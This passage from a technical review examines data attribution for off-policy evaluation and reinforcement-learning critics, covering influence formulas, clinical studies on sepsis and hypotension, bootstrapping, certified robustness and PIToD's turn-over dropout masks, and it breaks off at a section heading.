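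Mann, Penedones and colleagues had already used the faster calculation to remove whole trajectories in *Adaptive Lambda Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning* (2016). They wanted to choose $\lambda$, which controls the mix of targets of different lengths, from one-step targets at $\lambda = 0$ to full returns at $\lambda = 1$. For each candidate value, they leave out one trajectory, solve for the critic's weights, and compare its predictions with the returns of the missing trajectory. They leave out whole trajectories because correlations between transitions could otherwise bias the measured errors.

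The program starts with the inverse for the full dataset and removes a trajectory's transitions one at a time. Removing a trajectory of $H$ steps takes about $HD^2$ operations, so repeating this for every trajectory takes about as much computation as fitting the critic. On a random walk, the puzzle game 2048 and Mountain Car, the method was much faster than refitting from scratch and performed about as well.

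Mann and colleagues' program computes the weights with each trajectory left out in turn, although they did not present this as data attribution. Subtracting the original weights and multiplying the difference by a starting state's features would give the influence of each patient or episode on that state's value. For a linear critic, these scores also avoid the problem of sequences, because all of a trajectory's transitions are removed together.

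### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each recorded trajectory a weight that reflects how much more likely the evaluation policy was to produce its actions than the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, which collected the data:

$$w_j = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The standard estimate is the average of $w_jG_j$ over $N$ trajectories, where $G_j$ is the return. Deleting trajectory $j$ changes it by

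$$I_j = \frac{\hat v - w_jG_j}{N-1}.$$

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight $W$ instead of by $N$, which usually reduces the variance, and its influence formula is

$$I_j = \frac{w_j}{W - w_j}\,(\hat v - G_j).$$

Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward using only the actions that preceded it. Its influence formula is the standard one with $w_jG_j$ replaced by the trajectory's sum of separately weighted rewards. In all three cases, a program that has stored the estimate and the total weight can compute each influence in constant time.

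The estimators respond differently to the same trajectory. If the evaluation policy always picks the same action in a given state, a trajectory that departs from it even once has a weight of zero. Deleting that trajectory changes the standard estimate by $\hat v/(N-1)$ and leaves the weighted estimate unchanged. The per-decision estimate still includes the rewards from before the departure. Gottesman and colleagues applied all three estimators to one simulated cancer dataset. The influence distributions had different shapes, and each estimator had a different set of five most influential trajectories. Expert clearance of a record for one estimator may therefore be weak evidence that another estimator is reliable.

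When trajectories are long, few of them may have nonzero weight. If the recorded policy takes the recommended action with probability 0.85 at each of 30 steps, fewer than 1 in 100 trajectories match the recommendations at every step, and each of those has a weight of about 131. With 1,000 trajectories, the weighted estimate then depends on about eight of them.

Importance sampling has no dead-end check, because trajectories with unsupported actions drop out of the average. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) shows how this can mislead on sepsis records. Weighted importance sampling rates both the AI Clinician, a learned policy for sepsis, and a policy that never gives drugs above the doctors' own treatment. The estimate for the no-drug policy ignores most of the samples and is probably inflated. The paper compares policies at a few representative cases,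 called prototypes. At two prototypes, the AI Clinician recommends a combination of fluids and vasopressors that never occurs in the data. This reveals a lack of support for a whole group of patients, whereas a dead end reveals it at only one transition.

Doubly robust estimators combine importance weights with a critic's predictions. Gottesman and colleagues' influence formula for these estimators assumes that the critic was trained on independent data. If the critic was trained on the same trajectories, deleting one also changes the critic's predictions. The formula omits that effect, as frozen-target attribution does.

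### The cancer simulator

A simulator lets researchers compare flags with the actual error of an estimate. Gottesman and colleagues simulated tumour growth with four state variables and a monthly decision about chemotherapy. The evaluated policy treats the patient for 15 months and then stops until month 30. The policy that generated the data follows the same plan but takes a random action 30 percent of the time. They present four cases.

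| Simulated data | Error in the value estimate | What the method flagged | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic tumour growth, enough trajectories | under 1% | nothing | treat the estimate as reliable |
| Deterministic tumour growth, too few trajectories | 38% | an influential sequence that ends in a dead end | reject without expert review |
| Mildly random tumour growth | 8% | several transitions on the expected course of treatment | expert review, probably acceptance |
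| More random tumour growth with extreme outliers | 23% | transitions that start near the expected course and depart sharply from it | expert review, probably rejection |

The case with too few trajectories is the best evidence for the dead-end check. The estimate was off by more than a third, and the method identified the reason without using the true value. In a hospital dataset, nobody could have plotted the expected course of treatment beside the records to see that they did not overlap.

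The two cases that call for expert review are weaker evidence, because Gottesman and colleagues predict what a clinician would decide instead of asking one. The predictions are reasonable, but they don't show whether clinicians can tell an unusual patient from an ordinary one when tumour growth varies widely. All four cases are also illustrations, so they don't show how often the method misses a bad evaluation. Estimating that would require generating many datasets and recording how often a large error occurs without any flag.

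### The intensive-care study

The clinical study concerns acute hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure, in intensive care. It uses records from MIMIC-III, a public database of admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Gottesman and colleagues found 1,733 suitable admissions and, to limit computation, used 346 of them to construct a policy and another 346 to evaluate it. The evaluation set has 6,863 transitions, between 7 and 49 per patient, all from the first 48 hours.

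A state has 29 variables, which cover measurements, tests and earlier treatments. An action combines one of four amounts of intravenous fluid with one of four amounts of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The evaluated policy takes the most common action among the 50 most similar recorded states, so it represents common practice. The reward depends on the mean arterial pressure in the next state. It is $-1$ at 40 mmHg, $-0.15$ at 55, $-0.05$ at 60, and 0 at 65 or above. If the patient produces enough urine, there is no penalty at 55 or above.

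Influence analysis flagged six transitions, fewer than one in a thousand. An intensivist on the research team examined them alongside charts of the patient's condition before and after. One transition, which had an influence of 29 percent on the estimate, began with a large, untreated drop in blood pressure. The patient was alert, urine output was normal, and the other pressure readings were stable, so the intensivist concluded that the low reading was a measurement error or a brief, clinically unimportant episode. Gottesman and colleagues replaced the reading with the patient's most recent normal value, 80 mmHg, and reran the evaluation, and the transition no longer crossed the threshold.

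In another flagged transition, the patient's level of consciousness fell suddenly and blood pressure worsened, but treatment did not begin until the next time step. The intensivist attributed the delay to a time-stamp error. After the team moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, this flag disappeared as well.

The team's data preparation may explain why a single reading had so much influence. For blood pressure, the state holds the lowest value since the previous decision, so one falsely low reading represents the whole interval. The database also rarely records a decision not to treat, so the team added a decision point wherever the pressure fell below 60 mmHg and no other decision occurred within an hour. One false reading could therefore have created both the dangerous state and the apparent choice not to treat it. Such records are probably rare in the data, and a record with few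 neighbours has more influence.

Finding two likely data faults among six records is useful, since no doctor could review all 6,863. But the study didn't compare flagged records with unflagged ones, so it's unclear how many faults the intensivist would have found in six transitions chosen at random. The paper shows the other four flagged transitions, two of them from the same patient, but reports no verdict on them. It also doesn't report how much the policy's estimated value changed after the corrections. If a record is no longer flagged after correction, the estimate depends less on it but isn't necessarily closer to the truth, and correcting only influential records could introduce bias.

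The 29 percent figure may also be inexact, because the published formula is only approximate when a patient stays in one neighbourhood for several consecutive steps, as can happen when the patient is stable. Removing each of the six flagged transitions in turn and evaluating the policy again would give the true influences, and would take six extra runs.

### Faults that single deletions miss

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* examines a timing fault that affects all the data, unlike a wrong time stamp in one record, which stands out because the neighbouring records are correct. Researchers often force irregular clinical decisions onto a regular schedule. In a simulated trial, this produced policies that performed badly when the intervals between decisions were unpredictable. Standard retrospective evaluation on data with the same schedule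 could not detect this weakness. Removing one transition would not reveal it either, because every remaining transition has the same distortion.

Reviewers can find some shared faults by starting from implausible predictions. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) looked for patients for whom a sepsis model recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. Clinicians then compared the simulated course of treatment with the actual one. They found a bias towards discharge, a preference for high vasopressor doses that may have come from small samples, and patients whom the model expected to leave hospital while still on vasopressors. The method needs a model that can simulate patients, and it does not trace predictions to particular records. However, it could find suspicious values, which influence analysis could then trace to their sources.

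Clinical researchers seem to have made little use of either FQE or influence scores. A limited search found no later study that flags transitions for expert review. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates learned treatment policies on a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. It also applies a six-step checklist to three widely cited clinical papers and finds that none reports FQE or an equivalent model-based estimate. In security research, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) use influence functions to construct small data changes that cause the largest errors in off-policy value estimates.

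## Statistical sensitivity and corrupted data

In statistics, an influence function describes how an estimator responds to a small change in the distribution that generated the data. Statisticians use it to work out how much an estimate would vary if they collected the data again. Let $T(P)$ be the value that an estimator would return with unlimited data from a distribution $P$, and let $P_\tau$ be the distribution that always produces the trajectory $\tau$. The influence function is

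$$\mathrm{IF}(\tau) = \frac{d}{d\epsilon}\, T\big((1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon P_\tau\big)\Big|_{\epsilon=0}.$$

With $K$ independent trajectories, the estimate $\hat v$ differs from $T(P)$ by roughly the average of their influences. These have mean zero, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat v) \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IF}(\tau)^2]}{K}.$$

If the recorded data replace $P$, deleting one trajectory changes the estimate by about $-\mathrm{IF}(\tau)/K$. The same derivative therefore gives both a standard error for the whole dataset and a score for each trajectory.

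The standard error and the effect of deleting one episode can differ greatly in size. Suppose every episode in the three-state chain starts at $s_1$ and ends with a reward of 2 or 0, each with probability one half. The value of $s_1$ is 0.81, and an episode's influence on it is $+0.81$ or $-0.81$. With 100 episodes, the standard error is 0.081, or 10 percent of the value. Deleting one episode changes the estimate by only about 1 percent, so no episode would reach Gottesman and colleagues' 5 percent threshold. With $K$ episodes, the effect of a deletion is typically smaller than the standard error by a factor of about $\sqrt K$, so an estimate can be imprecise without depending heavily on any one record. The squared deletion effects add up to roughly the variance, so computing the exact effect of deleting each trajectory in turn also gives a standard error for a linear critic.

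### FQE as a system of equations

Zhang and colleagues derive this influence function for FQE with differentiable critics. They consider episodes of $H$ steps without discounting and give each round of FQE its own parameters. $Q_{\theta_h}$ estimates the reward from step $h$ to the end, and $V_{\theta_h}$ is its average over the evaluation policy's actions. A trajectory contributes

$$z_h(\theta,\tau) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} \delta_{h,j}\,\nabla Q_{\theta_h}(s_j,a_j), \qquad \delta_{h,j} = r_j + V_{\theta_{h+1}}(s_{j+1}) - Q_{\theta_h}(s_j,a_j),$$

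to the equation for round $h$. FQE finds parameters for which these contributions sum to zero over all trajectories, in every round at once. (The signs here follow the usual TD error, the reverse of the paper's.)

To find how the solution moves, one differentiates all the equations with respect to all the parameters. For three steps, and up to a constant factor, the resulting matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Sigma_1 & -A_1 & 0\\ 0 & \Sigma_2 & -A_2\\ 0 & 0 & \Sigma_3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

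Each $\Sigma_h$ is the average of $\nabla Q_{\theta_h}\nabla Q_{\theta_h}^\top$, the curvature of one regression. Each $A_h$ measures how the labels in round $h$ depend on the parameters $\theta_{h+1}$ fitted in the previous round. The top row of the inverse contains $\Sigma_1^{-1}$, $\Sigma_1^{-1}A_1\Sigma_2^{-1}$ and $\Sigma_1^{-1}A_1\Sigma_2^{-1}A_2\Sigma_3^{-1}$, so an error in the fit for the last step affects the fit for the first through two sets of labels. Frozen-target attribution on the final regression keeps only $\Sigma_1^{-1}$.

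The influence of a trajectory on the policy's estimated value then simplifies to

$$\mathrm{IF}(\tau) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} w_h(s_j,a_j)\,\delta_{h,j}, \qquad w_h(s,a) = \nu_h^\top\,\Sigma_h^{-1}\,\nabla Q_{\theta_h}(s,a),$$

where $\nu_h$ is the average gradient of $Q_{\theta_h}$ at the states and actions that the evaluation policy reaches at step $h$. As in the removal formula for a linear critic, each term is a weight times a TD error. The leverage correction is missing because a single trajectory has a negligible effect on the fit when there are very many of them.

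In the tabular case, the weight is how often the evaluation policy reaches a state-action pair at step $h$ divided by how often the pair occurs in the data. If the policy reaches a pair half the time and the pair makes up 1 percent of the data, the weight is 50. Large effects within a trajectory can also cancel in its total, as when a lucky transition is followed by an unlucky one.

The derivation relies on several assumptions:

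- The trajectories are independent draws from one behaviour policy, and their number grows while the number of parameters stays fixed.
- The critic is three times continuously differentiable, and its parameters lie inside a bounded region. Zhang and colleagues expect the results to extend to networks with ReLU units, which have kinks.
- The critic's function class is complete for the policy. If one takes any function in the class and computes the reward plus its expected value at the next step, the result is also in the class.
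- The equations have exactly one solution in the limit of unlimited data, and the matrix of derivatives is invertible there.

A tabular critic always satisfies completeness, but the condition is hard to check for a neural network. If completeness fails, the theory can still describe how the estimates vary from dataset to dataset, but they may be centered on the wrong value. Completeness also makes the average TD error zero for every state and action, which removes the critic's second derivatives from $\Sigma_h$.

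An ordinary neural network does not satisfy the single-solution condition, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the function. Restricting the parameters to a region around one solution removes that problem, but any redundant parameters still make the matrix singular. The theory covers smooth nonlinear critics in general, but the theorem alone does not justify applying it to a large network.

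### Resampling whole episodes

The bootstrap, a resampling method unrelated to bootstrapped targets, can estimate a standard error without these formulas. It repeatedly draws a new dataset of the same size from the recorded one, with replacement, and recomputes the estimate on each. The spread of these estimates approximates the spread that new data would produce.

*Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) argues that bootstrapping must resample whole episodes, because transitions within an episode depend on one another. In a test on Cliff Walking, a small grid problem, with 10,000 bootstrap samples, resampling episodes closely reproduced the true distribution of fitted Q-evaluation's errors, while resampling single transitions gave a highly irregular distribution that did not match it.

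Dependence alone probably does not explain this result. Under completeness, the average TD error is zero given everything that happened earlier in the episode, so the errors at different steps are uncorrelated. The variance of an episode's influence is then the sum of the variances of its steps' contributions, and with enough data, drawing single transitions would give the same standard error as drawing whole episodes. The two methods can differ in small samples. For example, if a dataset holds three episodes that all follow the same path through ten states, 30 random draws from its 30 transitions miss at least one state 37 percent of the time, and the resampled data then contain no transition out of that state. Drawing whole episodes avoids this because each one contains the full path.

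Episodes are also the safer unit when the recorded state omits something important. If some patients are frailer than the data show, their outcomes may be worse than predicted at every step. In the extreme case where each patient has the same error throughout a 20-step stay, treating the steps as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. The same mistake would make several influential transitions from one patient look like separate pieces of evidence.

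The resampled estimates can also provide influence scores. Let $W_k$ be the number of times episode $k$ appears in a resample. To first order, the covariance between $W_k$ and the resampled estimate equals the effect of counting episode $k$ once more, and its negative approximates the effect of deleting the episode. This works for any critic that can be retrained, and each retraining updates the targets. However, with $K$ episodes and $B$ resamples, the noise in a typical score is about $\sqrt{K/B}$ times the score's size. For 1,000 episodes and 10,000 resamples, that is about a third. Hao and colleagues describe a subsampling procedure that cuts their method's running time by an order of magnitude, which would make this more practical.

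### Worst-case changes to the data

A standard error measures chance variation, but faulty records may bias an estimate in one direction. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, used influence functions to find the small changes in recorded states that would most alter an estimate. They studied deliberate corruption, but their method also works as a sensitivity test. They tested five estimators on simulated cancer and HIV treatment and on three control problems.

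Of the five estimators, one minimised the Bellman residual, three used importance sampling, and one was a weighted doubly robust estimator. The importance sampling estimators were the weighted version, the per-decision version, and a consistent per-decision version that normalises the weights at every step. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the average change over ten runs, as a percentage of the original estimate.

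| Estimator | Cancer | HIV | Gridworld | Cartpole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual | 0.9–1.0 | 343–441 | 95–98 | 0 | 0.05–0.07 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.7 | 0–0.1 | 0 | 0.02–0.05 | 100 |
| Per-decision | 9–11 | 1.4–2.4 | 97–98 | 4.5–41 billion | 98–100 |
| Consistent per-decision | 0.5–0.6 | 0.1–0.2 | 0 | 0 | 47–99 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 3.4–3.7 | 140–893 | 26–27 | 0 | 0.02–0.03 |

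Lobo and colleagues conclude that the Bellman residual, per-decision and doubly robust estimators are generally the most fragile. They suggest that normalised weights protect the other two by limiting the influence of any one record. The very large figure on Cartpole fits this explanation, since the per-decision estimator multiplies weights over many steps without normalising them. But much of the ranking reverses on Mountain Car, so robustness depends on both the estimator and the dataset.

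A small error also may not mean that an estimate is robust. The study changed only the states, and weighted importance sampling takes a weighted average of the recorded returns, so the estimate had to stay within the range of those returns. If all the trajectories in a dataset earned similar returns, the estimate would barely move however much the weights changed. The search also used a first-order approximation and found only a lower bound on the largest possible error, so a more damaging change could exist even where the table shows zero.

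It is uncertain how much of the data was corrupted to produce these figures. In the introduction, Lobo and colleagues attribute errors of more than 340 percent for HIV and 100 percent for Mountain Car to changes in 3 to 5 percent of the recorded states, but the caption of the results table gives the share as 1.0, which by their definition means every record. The comparison between estimators is therefore more informative than the size of any one error.

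Random changes of the same size had little effect, so the influence scores identified harmful directions. In the cancer and HIV data, however, changes that followed the influence scores worked almost as well when the records were chosen at random. Lobo and colleagues suspect that the records there had similar influence. An estimate can thus be very sensitive to coordinated errors even when no single record stands out.

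None of the five estimators is FQE or a semi-gradient TD critic. The Bellman residual estimator minimises a single differentiable loss, so standard influence functions apply to it. Influence functions for a TD critic would need the asymmetric matrix derived from its fixed-point equation.

### Guarantees for a policy's actions

Certification instead proves that no change below a certain size can alter a result. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides such guarantees for policies trained on recorded trajectories. The method splits the trajectories into groups, trains a separate policy on each group, and has the policies vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a group based only on that trajectory's contents, so adding or removing one trajectory affects only one policy. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different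 groups.

In the worst case, each change moves one vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. $K$ changes therefore cannot alter which action wins if the margin is greater than $2K$. If 50 policies vote 35 to 15, the margin is 20, so nine changes cannot alter the result. Ten changes could produce a tie, which a fixed ordering of the actions would decide.

Margins can be narrow in critical states, such as when the ball is about to reach the paddle in Pong. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested rules that add up votes from several recent states. These rules improved the guarantees on the game Freeway, where the right action tends to stay the same. Voting on the current state alone was often better on Breakout and a highway-driving task, where the right action changes more quickly. Freeway policies tolerated the most corrupted trajectories, and more groups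 generally raised the tolerance. QR-DQN and C51, two training methods that predict the whole distribution of returns, usually gave stronger guarantees than DQN, which predicts only the average.

Wu and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on the total reward after a given number of changes. They find every action that the changes could produce in each state, follow all the resulting paths, and take the lowest total. This calculation assumes a deterministic environment.

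Under this kind of guarantee, if an action can withstand nine changes, removing any nine or fewer trajectories cannot change that choice. The guarantee does not identify which trajectories led the policies to prefer the action, or which tenth one would matter. A low tolerance also does not prove that any recorded trajectory is influential, because the calculation assumes that every change flips a vote. The guarantee covers only the chosen action, so the critics' value estimates could change considerably while the votes stayed the same. It does not apply to a single critic trained on all the data.

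Splitting the data also changes what each critic can learn from bootstrapped targets. If the chain's long and short episodes fall into different groups, no critic can combine their exit rewards, and the long episode alone gives $s_1$ a value of 1.62 or 0 instead of 0.81. But the split reduces the computation needed for removal experiments. Measuring how deleting one trajectory affects the vote requires retraining only the policy for its group, which uses about 2 percent of the data if there are 50 groups.

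## Removal experiments on deep critics with replay buffers

A single deep critic trained from one replay buffer can't be split up like Wu and colleagues' voting policies, so testing each deletion takes a full training run. If the agent records one transition per update, a run of $I$ updates leaves about $I$ transitions in the buffer, and testing every deletion takes about $I^2$ updates. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?*, Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2023) needed about 8,000 seconds to train a standard agent for 100,000 environment steps. At that speed, retraining once for each recorded transition would take about 25 years.

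Their method, PI+ToD, scores a transition in about 10 milliseconds or less on average, so it could score all 100,000 in about 17 minutes without retraining. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) revised it as PIToD in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* Both versions adapt turn-over dropout, which Kobayashi and colleagues introduced for supervised learning in 2020.

### Fixed masks in place of retraining

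Turn-over dropout assigns each training example a fixed random set of units and switches those units off in every update on that example, whereas ordinary dropout picks a new random set at each training step. The switched-off units never receive a gradient from the example, so the subnetwork they form can approximate a network trained without it.

In PIToD, each experience $i$ (a transition in the buffer) has a mask $m_i$ of zeros and ones and a flipped mask $\tilde m_i = 1 - m_i$. Let $Q_{\phi,m_i}$ be the critic with only the parts that $m_i$ keeps, and $\pi_{\theta,m_i}$ the policy masked in the same way. An update on experience $i$ changes the critic by

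$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi\big(r_i + \gamma Q_{\bar\phi,m_i}(s'_i,a') - Q_{\phi,m_i}(s_i,a_i)\big)^2, \qquad a' \sim \pi_{\theta,m_i}(\cdot\mid s'_i),$$

where $\bar\phi$ belongs to the target network. The policy update raises the masked critic's value for the masked policy's action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, Q_{\phi,m_i}(s_i,a_\theta), \qquad a_\theta \sim \pi_{\theta,m_i}(\cdot\mid s_i).$$

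To "remove" the experience, one switches to the flipped mask. For any measure $L$ of the agent's performance, the estimated influence is

$$\hat\Delta_i = L(Q_{\phi,\tilde m_i},\,\pi_{\theta,\tilde m_i}) - L(Q_\phi,\,\pi_\theta).$$

A PIToD score is meant to approximate the effect of removing an experience while the rest of the buffer stays fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that a learner's responses to fixed logs cannot, in general, determine the effect of a change when the agent goes on to collect new data. It also gives a bandit example in which the effect with a fixed log and the effect with new data collection have opposite signs. An experience that looks harmful by its PIToD score may therefore still have led the agent to useful data.

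### From single experiences to groups of 5,000

| | PI+ToD (2023) | PIToD (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of removal | one experience | 5,000 consecutive experiences |
| Share of the network kept during training | about 90% | about 50% |
| What a mask switches off | individual units | whole networks in an ensemble of 20 |
| Main base algorithms | SAC, REDQ, DroQ | SAC |
| Outputs measured | error in Q-values | TD error, the critic's rating of the policy's actions, return, error in Q-values |
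| Repair experiments | no | yes |

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy algorithm that trains two critics, uses the smaller of their predictions in each target, and rewards some randomness in the agent's behaviour. REDQ uses ten critics, and DroQ adds dropout and layer normalization.

Masks make learning harder. In the 2023 experiments, returns fell as the masks switched off more units, so Hiraoka and colleagues kept 90 percent of them and added layer normalization. But this leaves little of the network for the estimate. With 256 units per layer, a flipped mask keeps about 26, and no update ever used so small a part alone. Some of the measured influence may come from the lost units instead of the missing experience. (The printed flipped mask also gives the trained units a weight of $-0.11$ instead of zero, because the original mask scales them up by $1/0.9$. This is probably a slip of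 notation.)

PIToD's two halves are about equal in size, so comparing $\tilde m_i$ with $m_i$ avoids this problem. Hiraoka and colleagues make that comparison in their accuracy checks, but for their return and Q-value error scores they compare half of the ensemble with all of it. They moved to groups of experiences because any single experience had a negligible effect in preliminary experiments. Masking whole networks and adding layer normalization gave the highest returns of the four designs they tested. They caution that the masks may still change what the agent learns, so the scores may not apply to ordinary SAC.

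Two groups' masks agree in ten of the 20 positions on average, and with 20 networks, 41 percent of pairs agree in more than ten. Hiraoka and colleagues describe agreement above 50 percent as very unlikely, but the binomial distribution they use is symmetric at a dropout rate of one half. In a run with 300 groups, a typical group has about six others whose masks match its own in at least 15 positions. Switching to that group's flipped mask therefore also removes much of what the network learned from those six.

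### Accuracy checks and computing time

The main experiments use four bodies that learn to move in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. An epoch is 5,000 steps, and training lasts 125 epochs for Hopper and 300 for the others.

To check accuracy, Hiraoka and colleagues measured how well each half of the critic fits the group's own experiences. The trained half should have the smaller squared TD error, so

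$$\big(y_i - Q_{\phi,\tilde m_i}(s_i,a_i)\big)^2 - \big(y_i - Q_{\phi,m_i}(s_i,a_i)\big)^2$$

should be positive, where $y_i$ is the target from the trained half. It was positive for more than 90 percent of experiences in all four tasks. A similar check on the policy succeeded for more than 70 percent in Hopper, 80 percent in Walker2d and Ant, and 90 percent in Humanoid.

For the critic, the chance rate for these checks is probably higher than the stated 50 percent, because the trained half supplies the target for both errors. Suppose the trained half values every state in some region at 100 and the untrained half values them at 90. For a transition within that region with reward 1 and a discount of 0.99, the target is $1 + 99 = 100$. The trained half's error is 0 and the untrained half's is 10, so the check succeeds even if neither half has trained on that transition. Applying the masks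 to transitions held out of training would give a fairer baseline. The check also covers only the sign of an experience's effect on its own prediction, but tracing a value estimate requires the size of the experience's effect on other states.

Hiraoka and colleagues estimated how long leave-one-out would take instead of running it. They multiplied the average time of one PIToD update by the number of updates leave-one-out would need. For Humanoid, the estimate was more than 40 million seconds (about 462 days), compared with 140,000 seconds (39 hours) for PIToD. PIToD saves time mostly because leave-one-out needs an additional training run of about 37 hours for each of the 300 groups. By the same arithmetic, applying leave-one-out to single experiences would take more than 6,000 years.

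Checking the scores does not require all 300 runs, however. Retraining with one of five Humanoid groups left out each time would take about eight days, and repeating the runs to average out the randomness of training would add to that.

### Influence and an experience's age

In the 2023 experiments, the SAC version failed on Humanoid, reaching a return of about 500, while the REDQ and DroQ versions reached about 3,000 and 5,000. The failing agent's Q-value error depended most on the oldest 40 percent of its experiences, and the successful agents' error on recent ones. In one of the four runs that Hiraoka and colleagues examined closely, the influence of old experiences began to grow at about 100,000 steps. They saw a similar pattern in some runs on Ant.

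PIToD showed a trend in the critic consistent with primacy bias, the tendency of an agent to overfit to its earliest data. The oldest groups of data had a growing influence on their own TD errors as training went on. The policy showed no clear trend.

Part of the trend in the critic could come from how often training uses each experience. If the buffer never drops anything and sampling is uniform, the expected number of uses of an experience recorded a fraction $x$ of the way through a run is proportional to $\ln(1/x)$, so an experience from the 10 percent mark gets about 22 times as many uses as one from the 90 percent mark. But frequency of use doesn't explain why the policy showed no trend, or why the failing agent in 2023 relied on old data more than agents that sampled their buffers in the same way. Overfitting is still a plausible explanation for those differences, although the 2023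 experiments did not test whether deleting the old data would have rescued the failing agent.

### Repairing weak agents

PIToD's repair experiments use two separate criteria. To repair a policy, Hiraoka and colleagues find the group whose flipped mask gives the policy the highest return in new test episodes. To repair a critic, they find the group whose flipped mask gives the smallest error in the Q-values,

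$$L_{\text{bias}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \frac{|Q(s_t,a_t) - G_t|}{|G_t|}\Big],$$

where $G_t$ is the return observed from step $t$ of a test episode. They search every 50,000 steps and adopt the flipped mask for evaluation if it improves on the full network. Training continues on the whole buffer. "Deletion" here means switching to half of the ensemble, with the harmful experiences still in the data.

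The experiments used ten training runs per task and focused on the two that performed worst on each criterion. In Hopper, the average return of the two weakest policies rose from about 1,000 to more than 3,000, and returns in Walker2d also improved. In Humanoid, the average error of the two worst critics fell from about 30 to about 20 late in training, and critic error in Ant also fell. The reported figures are averages of two runs, with no stated spread across seeds. The repairs also helped DroQ and a version of SAC that resets its networks every 100,000 steps.

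These gains do not show that the selected experiences caused the poor performance. By the end of a Hopper run, the search has tried about 125 halves of the policy ensemble and kept the best. Those halves would differ even if their masks were unrelated to the data, and the best of them could easily beat a failing full policy. Hiraoka and colleagues report no control that searches the same number of random masks that played no part in training. Some of the experiences identified as lowering returns involved stumbling or falling, which makes the selection plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with groups chosen at random.

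Measuring return also took up to 3 million additional environment steps, twice as many as the longest training runs used. *A Snapshot of Influence* uses gradient scores instead of masks to filter records for PPO, an algorithm that discards its data after each round of updates.

In a further experiment on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, the agent received 5,000 corrupted experiences halfway through training, whose rewards had the wrong sign and 100 times the normal size. Repairs reduced Q-value error in six of the eight tasks and improved returns, most clearly in a swimming task. The corrupted experiences also strongly influenced the critic's TD errors in seven tasks.

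But the corrupted experiences counted as helpful when scored by Q-value error. Switching to their flipped mask increased the critic's error, so a search for the smallest error would not select them for removal. The repairs must have improved the critics by switching to the flipped masks of other groups. Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that the corrupted experiences kept the agent from learning properly from the others.

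### How an effect crosses the masks

A flipped mask keeps only networks that received no gradient from the experience. Those networks may still be influenced by it, because other experiences' targets come partly from networks that did train on it. Hiraoka and colleagues recognise this in an appendix. Their proof that the flipped part is unaffected assumes that each masked network depends almost entirely on its own experience. That is hard to reconcile with an ensemble of 20 networks, each trained on about half of all groups. They do not measure how much influence reaches the flipped part through the targets.

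This paragraph is an inference from the published update rule, not a finding of the paper. Suppose experience $i$ trains half of the ensemble. The target for another experience $k$ is computed from the networks in $k$'s mask, some of which learned from $i$. That target then updates every network in the mask, including some that never trained on $i$. This happens whenever $k$'s mask contains at least one network from each half, which is true of about 99.8 percent of masks when each half has ten networks.

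For example, an ensemble critic might average the predictions of two tables, $A$ and $B$, with all values starting at zero and $\gamma = 0.9$. The data contain an exit from $s_3$ with reward 1, which trains only $A$, and a step from $s_2$ to $s_3$ with reward 0, which trains both.

| | Table $A$ | Table $B$ | Correct value without the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V(s_3)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $V(s_2)$ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

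The target for $s_2$ is 0.9 times the average of 1 and 0, so both tables learn 0.45 there. Switching to $B$ correctly removes the exit's effect at $s_3$ but leaves all of its effect at $s_2$. The estimated influence at $s_2$ is therefore zero, the same error that frozen-target attribution makes. The recursion for a critic with a target network avoids this error.

More data can reduce the leak. If a second copy of the step from $s_2$ to $s_3$ trains only $B$, its target is 0.9 times $B$'s own value at $s_3$, which is 0. Training then settles at 0.9 for $A$ and 0 for $B$, and the flipped mask gives the right answer at both states. This works because PIToD uses the same mask for the target and the prediction. With 20 tables, separating the values requires copies of the step in many groups with different masks, and it is slow because differences between the tables converge about 21 times more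 slowly than their average. A step that appears in only one group, such as a rare route to a reward, would still leak.

A group can also affect networks outside its mask without bootstrapping, because all the networks in an update share one error. Suppose one group gives a state a target that is much too low and the other groups give it normal targets. Updates on the faulty group lower the predictions of the networks in its mask. The average prediction is then too low for the other groups' targets, so updates on those groups raise the predictions of all the networks in their masks. The networks that never trained on the faulty group are raised too, and end up above their normal value. In a tabular ensemble of 20, trained to convergence on fixed labels with many groups, switching to the flipped mask gives the right sign for a group's effect on the value but overstates the effect by a factor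 of about 20.

The same mechanism could explain the result for corrupted rewards. If the networks not trained on the corrupted group had learned to offset those that were, they would overestimate values when used alone, and switching to them would increase the Q-value error. Comparing the flipped critic's values with those of a critic retrained without the corrupted group would test this.

### Exact replay in a tabular driving agent

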